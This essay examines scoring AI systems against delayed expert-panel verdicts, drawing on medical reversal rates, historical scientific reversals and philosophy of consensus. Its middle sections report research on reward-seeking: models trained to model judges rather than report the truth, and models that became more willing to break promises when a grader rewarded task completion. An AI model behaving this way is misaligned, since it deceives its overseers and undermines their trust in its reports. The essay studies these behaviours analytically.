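Even an uncorrected score against opinion contains some information about who is right. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho asked online participants to forecast American politics, the economy and the COVID-19 pandemic. They scored each forecast by the Brier score it would receive on average if the crowd's probabilities were correct. Forecasters' average scores on this measure had a correlation of 0.66 with their actual accuracy. The measure was mainly useful for filtering out people prone to large errors, and was worse at distinguishing between strong forecasters. A laboratory could similarly use the panel's verdicts to reject a careless assistant, but they would be less useful for finding one that understood the subject better than the panel.

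### If truth is what experts would finally agree on

All of this assumes that a claim can be true while experts reject it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce seems at first to deny that. In 1878 he described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". If truth is a kind of agreement, scoring an AI against expert agreement might seem the same as scoring it against the truth.

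Peirce meant a much more demanding kind of agreement than a panel's vote. By 1901 he was describing truth as an ideal limit that scientific belief would approach if investigation went on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) also quotes his 1908 remark that truth cannot be "any actual satisfaction", only the satisfaction people would find if they took inquiry as far as it could go. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, explains the idea using Peirce's comparison with π. Someone working out its decimal places gets ever closer to the number but never finishes. Similarly, the number of people who agree on a belief can't guarantee that it is true, because later inquiry might still find a mistake.

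A follower of Peirce therefore still needs *s* and *f*. Here *s* is the chance that the 2032 panel accepts a claim that inquirers would accept in the end, and *f* is the chance that it accepts a claim they would not. A panel's verdict can differ greatly from the eventual one, as Wegener's theory of continental drift shows. His contemporaries called it impossible, and geologists began to take it seriously only in the 1960s. A panel judging the theory when Wegener died in 1930 would almost certainly have rejected it, though later inquiry supported it.

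A later verdict isn't necessarily closer to the limit either. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected that "nearer than" has a clear meaning for numbers but not for theories. Cheryl Misak, who defends a version of Peirce's view, concedes that inquiry "can go very wrong for generations". Richard Rorty went further, arguing that people could agree on a belief for any length of time and still overturn it later, so truth defined this way can't serve as a goal. Legg replies that scientists can still compare two theories by how successfully they make new predictions. That helps with claims about how a training method performs, where predictions are possible, but much less with claims about whether an AI system is conscious.

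Peirce came to treat convergence as something inquirers have to hope for rather than a guarantee. This matters for the most conceptual questions in AI safety. If experts would never converge on an answer, then on Peirce's account there may be no true answer for them to get wrong. An AI could still be scored against a panel's vote, but the score would measure only how well it predicted that vote.

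Hanson quotes Peirce's definition and leaves open whether the final opinion describes the world as it really is. He argues that people care about that opinion anyway, and that it is hard to find a better estimate of the truth to use in rewarding academics. This is a reasonable defence of using experts' verdicts when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show that the verdict on any given date is a good estimate of the truth.

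Hanson's reasons for expecting convergence are also mixed. In theory, two ideal reasoners who start with different beliefs, neither completely certain, will come to agree if they keep seeing the same relevant evidence. Hanson adds that real people have a strong tendency to agree once they hear each other's views, often faster than decision theory can justify. He finds this encouraging because it makes questions easier to settle. But if experts agree before the evidence warrants it, their consensus is a less reliable guide to whether a claim is true.

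### Learning to model the judges

An AI system trained on expert verdicts might therefore become good at modelling experts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by planning complicated actions and predicting what the security camera will show. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. To predict that picture, the system must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera, and the people in charge want it to tell them so.

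They could train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using examples from simple cases where people can be confident of the answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the system has worked out into plain language, making it what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. Or it might learn to predict what a person would conclude from watching the video, making it what they call a human simulator. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training scores don't favour the translator. But when the camera shows a false picture that hides a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

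This is the best case, in which people never make mistakes during training. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people do make mistakes, training will select the human simulator, because it copies them. The formula for *a* gives the same result. A direct translator reports *p*, a human simulator reports the chance of acceptance, and the two are equal only if experts make no errors or their errors cancel out.

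An assistant can score much better by predicting the experts' verdicts than by being right. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and experts accept 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The experts then get 12 true claims and four false ones wrong. An assistant that knew which claims were true and reported this with complete confidence would score 1 on those 16 claims and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.16, where lower is better. If it also knew the experts' error rates, it could report 0.8 for true claims and 0.1 for false ones, and average 0.132. An assistant that could predict every verdict would average 0, even if it didn't know which 16 the experts had got wrong.

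Waiting until 2032 reduces this advantage, since better-informed experts should make fewer mistakes, but some advantage remains as long as any of their mistakes are predictable. Developers also can't wait six years for each round of training, so they would probably train on quick verdicts and hope that the assistant's habits carry over to slow ones, much like training the vault's reporter on simple cases.

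Some evidence now suggests that training can teach models to follow their judges. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, at several stages of reinforcement learning. An automated grader scored the model's outputs, and training made high-scoring behaviour more common. These versions of o3 had no safety training.

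A model usually behaves the same way whether it is optimizing for the task or for the grader's reward, because the grader is meant to reward doing the task properly. To tell these two aims apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

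| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, which would have looked like good character to anyone who saw only those runs. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, its tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though more on some tasks than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

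Højmark and colleagues found a stronger effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training that encouraged it to cheat on tests, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These experiments show that ordinary training for capability can increase a model's attention to its judge, without anyone intending it. Delayed consensus scoring would add a direct reward for that attention. The experiments don't show that a model can predict a panel's opinion six years ahead. An automated grader that scores code within minutes is much easier to learn about than a future panel, and safety training might weaken the tendency.

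### Asking for two numbers

The protocol avoids one source of confusion by asking separately for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that experts will accept it. An assistant that is 90% sure of a claim but less sure that experts will accept it can report 0.9 and 0.73, instead of combining the two into one number. The Bayesian Truth Serum, an earlier method of scoring survey answers without knowing the truth, also asks people for both their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's.

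The verdict tests only the 0.73 forecast. Another assistant would make the same forecast if it gave the claim a 70% chance of being true, was certain that experts would accept it if true, and gave them a 10% chance of accepting it if false: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the panel upholds the claim, both assistants get the same score for their forecasts, although one believed the claim much more strongly. Asking them for *s* and *f* as well would show whether each assistant's numbers are consistent, but both sets are consistent here.

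If the belief is left unscored, the assistant gains nothing directly by moving it towards the experts' opinion, but it also gains nothing by making it accurate. An assistant trained only on its forecasts might come to answer carelessly when asked what is true, repeat its forecast with a small adjustment, or say whatever it thinks people want to hear. Telling the assistant that nobody will score its belief also may not convince it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out as an illustration, a model that had to choose between what users and graders preferred reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

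The laboratory can score an AI's beliefs directly on any claims that later experiments settle. If the panel judges those claims before seeing the results, the laboratory also learns how often its experts accept true and false claims, the rates needed for Liu and colleagues' correction. For example, if experiments confirm 50 claims and the panel had accepted 40 of them, the estimate of *s* is 0.8. But experiments tend to settle the more concrete claims, where experts probably make fewer mistakes. Applying those rates to claims about whether a model is hiding its intentions would make the panel look more reliable than it is, and the AI's good record on testable claims might not carry over to them either.

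When no experiment settles a claim, the difference between the assistant's belief and its forecast of expert opinion is still useful. If the assistant gives a belief of 0.9 and a forecast of 0.73, it expects the experts to miss something, and the laboratory can ask what. If the assistant identifies a flaw in an experiment or a result that few people have read, researchers can examine it straight away.

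## How often do experts reverse themselves?

A laboratory can correct a score for expert error only if it knows how often its experts are wrong, and nobody has measured that in AI safety. The best figures come from medicine, where researchers publish conclusions with dates and often test the same treatment again. Measured reversal rates in medicine range from 4% to 40%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

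### Conclusions of single studies

The longest follow-up covers research on liver disease. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, examined the main conclusion of each of 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists judged these conclusions in 2000 without knowing who had reached them, when, or by what method. Each specialist could call a conclusion still true, obsolete but not false, or false, and three votes were normally enough to decide. After an update in 2009, 284 of the conclusions (60%) counted as true, 90 (19%) as obsolete and 100 (21%) as false.

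This panel did much the same job as the one in delayed consensus scoring. Only five of its 474 verdicts changed between 2000 and 2009, even though three members had left and two had joined. However, the researchers asked the panel to revise its earlier answers where necessary rather than start afresh, which may have reduced the number of changes.

The conclusions had a half-life of 45 years, so about half were no longer considered true after that time. Clough (2002), in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, warned doctors that by retirement, half of what they had learned in medical school would be "false or obsolete". Almost half of the failed conclusions were obsolete rather than false. For example, a finding about a drug can stay correct long after doctors have stopped prescribing it.

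Scoring rules must specify in advance how to treat obsolete conclusions. If a forecaster had given all 474 conclusions a 90% chance of holding up, the average Brier score would be 0.18 if obsolete conclusions counted as true, 0.33 if they counted as false, and 0.22 if they were excluded. The forecaster would look reasonably good under the first rule, but under the second would score worse than someone who always said 50%.

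A study with a shorter follow-up and more carefully selected research found fewer reversals. POEMs, an alerting service for family doctors, searches about a hundred journals a month for sound studies that could change how doctors treat patients. Researchers took 408 randomised trials that the service summarised between 2002 and 2005, and compared each result with what DynaMed, a reference work for doctors, reported in 2019. After 12 to 17 years, the newer evidence contradicted 35 of the results (9%), and the raters couldn't classify another 14.

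In 18 of the reversals, a treatment that had looked better than the alternative turned out not to be, and in 17, a treatment that had looked no better turned out to help. In 2003, for instance, a trial with 184 children found that a steroid brought no important relief from sore throats. By 2009, a review of eight trials had found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. The 9% may understate the error rate, because the researchers counted a result as standing even if nobody had tested it again.

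Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 45 studies from 1990 to 2003 that claimed a treatment worked and had more than 1,000 citations each. Later studies that were larger or better controlled contradicted seven of them (16%), found much weaker or more limited benefits for another seven, and confirmed 20. The other 11 remained largely unchallenged. Of the 34 that researchers had properly retested, 21% were contradicted and 41% were either contradicted or weakened.

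Of the highly cited studies, 39 were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and six were not. Later research contradicted or weakened the findings of nine of the randomised trials and five of the other six studies. When a study isn't randomised, the people who take a treatment may have been healthier to begin with. In 1991, a study that followed 48,470 women suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected against heart disease. A randomised trial of 16,608 women found in 2002 that the therapy raised the risk.

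Research on liver disease didn't show the same advantage for randomisation. An earlier analysis of the same 474 conclusions, *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues, 2002), found that 85% of those from randomised trials and 87% of those from non-randomised studies survived for 20 years. For meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, the figure was 57%. Part of the explanation may be that this measure counts obsolescence as failure, and a better treatment can make obsolete a conclusion that an older one worked, but not a conclusion that it didn't. Among the randomised trials, negative conclusions lasted far longer than positive ones, with estimated 50-year survival of 68% and 14%.

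### Treatments already in use

The failure of a treatment already in use is better evidence about expert judgment than the failure of a single study, because the treatment has persuaded at least some doctors and the study may never have persuaded anyone. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) counted "medical reversals", in which a randomised trial finds that an existing practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They found 396 among 3,017 randomised trials published in two journals from 2003 to 2017 and a third from 2011 to 2017.

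That is 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, which doctors had not yet adopted and so could not abandon. Among the 1,644 trials of existing practices, the rate was 24%. One of these practices, recommended by national guidelines, was putting long compression stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were about as common with the stockings as without them, and 5% of the patients wearing them had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others.

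Other counts of this kind differ widely. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of one general medical journal, in which 40% of the articles that re-examined an established practice found evidence for reversing it. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) reports 64 reversals among 495 trials (13%) of established practices in cancer medicine.

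The tested practices are probably worse than average, because researchers have more reason to run a trial when a practice already looks doubtful. The results therefore don't show that a quarter of what doctors do is useless. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if they could document any use outside a trial, even if only a minority of doctors had adopted it. Later systematic reviews confirmed 209 of their 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

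In the cancer study, doctors had been using the practices for a median of at least nine years before the trial that found them ineffective. If a panel had judged these practices six years after doctors adopted them, it would probably have upheld at least half.

### Reviews of all the evidence

Systematic reviews are closer to a field's considered opinion, because reviewers gather all the studies they can find on a question. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes thousands of these reviews and updates many of them, so old conclusions can be compared with new ones. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, found that 254 of the reviews available in 1998 had been updated by 2002, and that the conclusions of 23 of those (9%) had changed. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new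 evidence*, looked at 204 reviews from 2010 that pooled results on their main question and had been updated by June 2017, and found that eight (4%) had a new conclusion.

Conclusions rarely changed, partly because there was often no new evidence. All 23 changes that French and colleagues found were in the 137 reviews that had added new studies, a rate of 17%. But some of these changes were not reversals. Several reviews had altered their question or the outcomes they measured, and in another the conclusion was only stated with more confidence after a second trial agreed with the first.

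A review's conclusions also depend on how its authors interpret the results. In 11 of the updated reviews, the main result gained or lost statistical significance, but only four of those reviews changed their conclusions. Researchers have since compiled MedChangeQA, a dataset of Cochrane questions whose answers changed, to test language models.

### Why the rates differ

The table sets out what each group of researchers counted.

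| What the researchers followed up | How they judged it | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 474 conclusions about liver disease, 1945–1999 | Vote of a specialist panel | 10 to 64 years | 21% false, 19% obsolete |
| 408 trials selected for family doctors, 2002–2005 | Comparison with a reference work | 12 to 17 years | 9% reversed |
| 45 highly cited studies claiming a benefit, 1990–2003 | Comparison with larger or better studies | Up to about 14 years | 16% contradicted, 16% weakened |
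| 1,644 trials of existing practices, 2003–2017 | Result of the trial, checked against later reviews | Not measured | 24% reversed |
| 254 updated Cochrane reviews from 1998 | Old conclusion compared with new | 4 years | 9% changed |
| 204 updated Cochrane reviews from 2010 | Old conclusion compared with new | Up to 7 years | 4% changed |

The panel's verdict in delayed consensus scoring should resemble a Cochrane review more than a single study, because the panel would consider everything published by the judging date. This suggests that the lower reversal rates are the better guide. But the reviews covered only four to seven years, and conclusions can stop being accepted much later. In the liver research, 85% of conclusions were still considered true after 20 years, but only 52% after 40.

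Only some changes in expert opinion are consensus reversals. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes between the discovery of a new treatment, the replacement of a good treatment by a better one, and the reversal of a practice that never worked. If a review moves from "there is too little evidence to say" to "this drug works", it adds a conclusion without rejecting an earlier one. A panel as unsure as the earlier review would have cancelled the claim, so no forecaster would have received a misleading score.

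Experts sometimes reverse themselves because the world has changed, and they were right both times. Doctors used to recommend aspirin to prevent first heart attacks. The risk of heart disease has since fallen, partly because fewer people smoke, and the bleeding aspirin can cause now seems to outweigh its benefit for many people. A claim that a monitoring tool catches deceptive AI models could similarly stop being true if later models behave differently, so the laboratory should say which models the claim covers.

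None of these rates can be used directly in Liu and colleagues' correction, which needs separate error rates for true and false claims. A reversal rate is usually the share of accepted claims that later fail. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 claims were true, and the experts accepted 48 of the true ones and four of the false ones. If all their mistakes were discovered, they would reverse four of the 52 accepted claims, or 8%, and 12 of the 48 rejected claims, or 25%. A count of abandoned treatments would include only the reversals of accepted claims, so the experts would look much more reliable than they are.

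Even the moderate rates could distort an AI's score. Suppose a panel's verdicts were wrong 21% of the time, as often as the liver conclusions were false. An assistant that knew the truth about every claim and reported it with complete confidence would have an average Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time.

### Scoring Wegener in 1930 and 1970

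Continental drift shows how experts can affect a claim's score by wrongly rejecting it. In Hanson's imagined market, Wegener offers a small bet on his theory at odds of one to four, which implies at least a 20% chance of vindication. Geologists who call the theory impossible must then accept that figure or bet enough money to drive the price down, because ridicule alone would not change it.

Delayed consensus scoring would not have required anyone to bet against him, and the result would have depended on when it was judged. In the table, a sceptic gives the theory a 2% chance.

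| Forecast made in 1915 | Score if judged in 1930 (theory rejected) | Score if judged in 1970 (theory accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Wegener, 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Sceptic, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes the international reaction to his theory of continental drift as "militantly hostile", apart from a few converts. In 1930 the sceptic would have scored almost perfectly, and an AI trained on that verdict would have learned to assign such theories an even lower probability than Wegener did. By 1970, the sceptic would have been behind by 0.32.

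One vindicated theory doesn't show that 20% was the right probability. If the two forecasters had given the same probabilities to a hundred widely rejected theories, the one who said 20% would have had the better average score only if experts eventually accepted more than 11 of them, since 11% is halfway between the two forecasts. Nobody has a count of rejected theories that would settle this. But if a panel had judged all hundred before experts came to accept any of them, the forecaster who said 2% would have scored better regardless of how many were true.

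The wording of the question would also have affected the score. Hamilton points out in *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time* that Wegener wrongly thought the continents were rafts floating about in denser material. A panel in 1970 would have said yes if asked whether continents move, but it might have given a split verdict of 0.9 if asked about "Wegener's theory". The forecast of 0.2 would then have scored (0.2 − 0.9)² = 0.49.

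It's also hard to say how long the panel should have waited. Pellegrini (2019) contrasts explanations from the sociology of science with the standard account, in which opponents gave in only when the evidence, especially from marine geology, became irrefutable. That took about half a century, which no one could have known in 1915.

### A faster reversal in medicine

Doctors changed their minds about stomach ulcers much sooner. For most of the twentieth century they blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid, and few believed bacteria could thrive in the stomach. In 1982 the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from samples of patients' stomachs. They proposed that it caused ulcers, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. Trials then showed that ulcers were much less likely to return after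 antibiotics cleared the infection. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

Someone who gave the bacterial theory a 20% chance in 1984 would probably have scored 0.04 two years later and 0.64 after ten. The reversal was quicker than in geology partly because doctors could treat the infection and see whether the ulcers came back. A laboratory can expect similarly quick corrections on claims it can test by training a model, but not on claims about models that nobody can build yet.

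### A mathematical belief that fell in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2*n*. A grid gives more if its spacing is chosen so that points can be one unit apart in many different directions. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can then reach about *n* raised to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

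A model from OpenAI (2026) disproved the conjecture in May. It found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a polynomial factor, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large *n* becomes. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

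According to OpenAI, mathematicians had generally believed since 1946 that the grids were essentially the best possible. If a scheme had scored forecasts against that belief in April 2026, an AI that gave the conjecture a 95% chance of being true would have scored 0.0025 (lower is better). A month later, the same forecast would have scored 0.90. In April, an AI that had found reasons to doubt the conjecture would have scored better by not reporting its doubt.

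This was a weaker reversal than the one over ulcers, because mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true but don't accept a statement as established until someone proves it. A careful panel would have called the question open and cancelled the claim. OpenAI's description of earlier opinion also can't show how confident mathematicians were, as a survey taken at the time could. In AI safety, where proofs are rare, it will be much harder to distinguish between expecting a claim to be true and accepting it.

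### Does history give reason to distrust today's experts?

Philosophers of science disagree about what cases like these show. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) lists theories that were successful in their day but described things that scientists now think don't exist, such as the aether and phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released. Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that don't. The pessimistic induction, an argument associated with him, concludes that today's successful theories will probably fail too.

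Six failures for every survivor would be a failure rate of about 86%. That is more than twice the share of all the liver conclusions that were false or obsolete by 2009, although positive conclusions from randomised liver trials failed at about that rate over 50 years. But Laudan collected examples of failure; he didn't estimate the rate by following a fixed set of theories to see how many survived. Poynard and colleagues chose their articles by a rule that ignored whether the conclusions had held up, so their 21% is a share of a defined sample.

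The medical figures don't refute Laudan either, because he was writing about theories of what the world is made of. Whether stockings prevent blood clots is a much narrower question, and the answer can stay the same even if scientists replace their theory of clotting. His argument applies more to claims about what goes on inside an AI model, such as whether it has goals, than to claims about how often the model gives false answers.

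A common reply to Laudan is that modern scientists use better methods than the chemists who believed in phlogiston. The evidence is mixed on whether better methods make findings last longer. Randomised trials held up much better than other studies in Ioannidis's sample, but sounder methods gave no clear advantage in the liver research.

Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right answer is among the theories they have thought of. Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence available at the time. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, whose inventors failed to consider explanations that later biologists accepted. He argues that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

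Most of the medical reversals don't support this argument. Everyone could imagine that a treatment might do nothing, and a trial tests whether it works or does nothing. Continental drift wasn't an unconceived alternative either, since geologists had heard of it and rejected it. They lacked a good account of how continents could move. Similarly, mathematicians knew that Erdős's conjecture might be false but had not thought of the construction that disproved it. Experts can therefore be wrong about a familiar claim because they have missed a mechanism or an example.

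Stanford's worry is more serious when experts have to explain a model's behaviour. If a model passes every honesty test, a panel might consider only two explanations, that the model is honest or that it has learned to recognise the tests, and overlook a third. A low reversal rate on simple yes-or-no questions would be weak evidence of how often panels overlook explanations.

The philosopher Peter Vickers argues in *What is future-proof science?* (2022) that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He maintains that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. In his view, the belief in fixed continents is not a counterexample because it never met the standard. Alai (2022), in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, notes that Vickers's position goes against the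 usual view that scientists may agree for purely social reasons.

Vickers's examples include "smoking causes cancer" and the statement that human beings evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. Such claims leave room for later discoveries. Biologists could revise their whole account of how smoking causes cancer and still hold that it does. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers answers Stanford by observing that even philosophers who doubt scientific theories will usually accept claims like these, for instance because scientists are rightly confident that there is no plausible alternative they haven't thought of.

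None of the medical studies recorded whether 95% of experts would have called a conclusion a fact, so their reversals are not counterexamples. The low rates for Cochrane reviews are consistent with the idea that conclusions become less likely to be reversed as evidence accumulates. But Vickers's record of no failures is hard to evaluate without a list of the claims that met his standard in, say, 1950. He offers 30 examples of established facts, but he chose them from what scientists believe today, so they can't include a claim that scientists have abandoned. Even in a random sample of 30 claims that met his standard, finding no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

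Nineteenth-century physics is the most awkward case for Vickers, because physicists then were confident of claims that relativity and quantum theory later overturned. He replies in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* that this community was not diverse enough to meet his standard, since it consisted of a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He adds that a more diverse community might have been more cautious. He can set a strict standard because he claims only that meeting it is sufficient for a claim to last, not that it is necessary.

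But such a strict test weakens his historical evidence. If nineteenth-century physics fails it, so do most scientific communities before the twentieth century, and many of the claims that pass will be fairly recent. That matters because most of the liver conclusions were still accepted after 20 years, but many of those were no longer accepted after 40.

His standard would also cover few of the verdicts the laboratory needs. Baig and colleagues found that AI safety researchers often disagree even about which research proposals are better. Such researchers would probably reach 95% agreement that a claim is a fact only if it were as general as Vickers's examples. One such claim might be that some safety training fails on some models. The laboratory wants to know whether one particular method will fail, and experts are much more likely to change their minds on a question that specific.

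## Which agreement should count, and when should the verdict be taken?

Few claims about a particular training method will ever pass Vickers's 95% test, so the laboratory's panel has to work with weaker agreement. It then needs a way to tell informed agreement from agreement that comes from copying or shared prejudice. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller asks when someone who can't check a claim independently may infer from experts' agreement that it is true. The laboratory will be in that position in 2032.

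### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

According to Miller, agreement counts when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation for it. Sometimes another explanation is better. In 1956, leading geneticists signed a joint report on the effects of atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They hid their major disagreements about safe doses because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

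To rule out explanations like this, Miller sets three conditions, which a group of experts can meet to varying degrees. One is that the experts share standards, meaning that they use key terms in the same sense and accept the same kinds of evidence. A 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo produced an agreed document on population, but it left phrases such as "reproductive rights" open to each delegation's interpretation, so some of the agreement was only on wording. Experts can share standards without agreeing about everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same equations, so their agreement on its predictions is genuine.

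Miller also requires varied evidence, meaning that different methods point to the same answer and nobody is ignoring or suppressing results that conflict with it. The number of experts who agree can't substitute for this. The philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that if a group blindly follows a guru, its shared opinion deserves no more trust than the guru's alone.

The remaining condition is that the experts are socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by studies of several different kinds, all of which turn out to have been partly funded by tobacco companies. The evidence is varied, but the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a consensus must come from "critical dialogue in which all relevant perspectives are represented". On her view, a field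 loses some of its ability to find mistakes if the people most likely to object are absent, even by accident, and even if the scientists in it are willing to hear criticism.

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher of science, is much more suspicious of consensus. She argues that scientists often converge because unrelated pressures happen to push them the same way. In Miller's account of the stomach ulcer case, for example, a prominent scientist's 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had more to gain from antacids that patients took for years than from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were independent, so even a varied group of doctors could have agreed and been wrong. Solomon concludes that consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical successes. This is rare, so lasting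 disagreement is usually healthy.

Miller accepts that such accidents happen, and so asks for varied evidence directly instead of assuming that varied people will supply it. This is a good reply, but it makes the panel's job harder, because the panel has to examine why the field believes what it does and whether anyone has a contrary result that the others have overlooked. Solomon's argument also gives the panel a reason to report a division of opinion instead of pressing its members towards a yes or a no.

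### How far AI safety researchers agree

Shared standards are weak in AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, and notes that researchers don't use even "feature" and "concept" consistently. The research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) ran into the same problem when it polled people interested in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Respondents interpreted words such as "consciousness" and "neglected" differently, which the group suspects caused some of their disagreement.

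CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports one poll in which 84% of respondents on a public forum agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 invited researchers was split on the same question, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought AIs would manage it only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave them a lot of control over training. A laboratory would have recorded a yes if it used the forum's answers, but no verdict if it used the panel's. Neither group was a fair sample of the field, because most of the forum's users come from the effective altruism movement and CaML's panel leaned towards people interested in animal welfare.

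Opinions also differ by profession. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
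| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers are close to a consensus on the first two statements, but the rest of the field doesn't share it. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. Across the whole sample, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning. The figures are rough because only a tenth of those invited took part and the safety group was about ten people, most from a single fellowship.

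Safety specialists disagree when asked for a number. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a 2026 conference on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. They also disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.

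That survey also started an argument about diversity of opinion. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by central figures to read, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in the field think. The commenter estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Someone replying on behalf of the survey said that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the results showed a wide range of views. Both points can be true, because a group may disagree widely about one question and still share an assumption that none of its members would challenge.

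### Choosing the panel

A panel of only safety researchers would give verdicts that reflect one of Field's camps, while many members of a panel drawn at random from machine learning wouldn't know the relevant research. The laboratory could appoint fifteen people: five who work on AI safety, five from machine learning more broadly, and five from fields such as statistics or computer security who have no stake in either camp. Most of them should have no financial tie to the developer, for the reason given in Miller's tobacco example. They also shouldn't all have formed their views with help from the same AI system.

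Opposing camps can help write the rules. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and commit in advance to what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger of AI over the next century. For delayed consensus scoring, each camp could nominate half of the claims and name the evidence it would accept. The two camps' biases in choosing claims would then partly offset each other.

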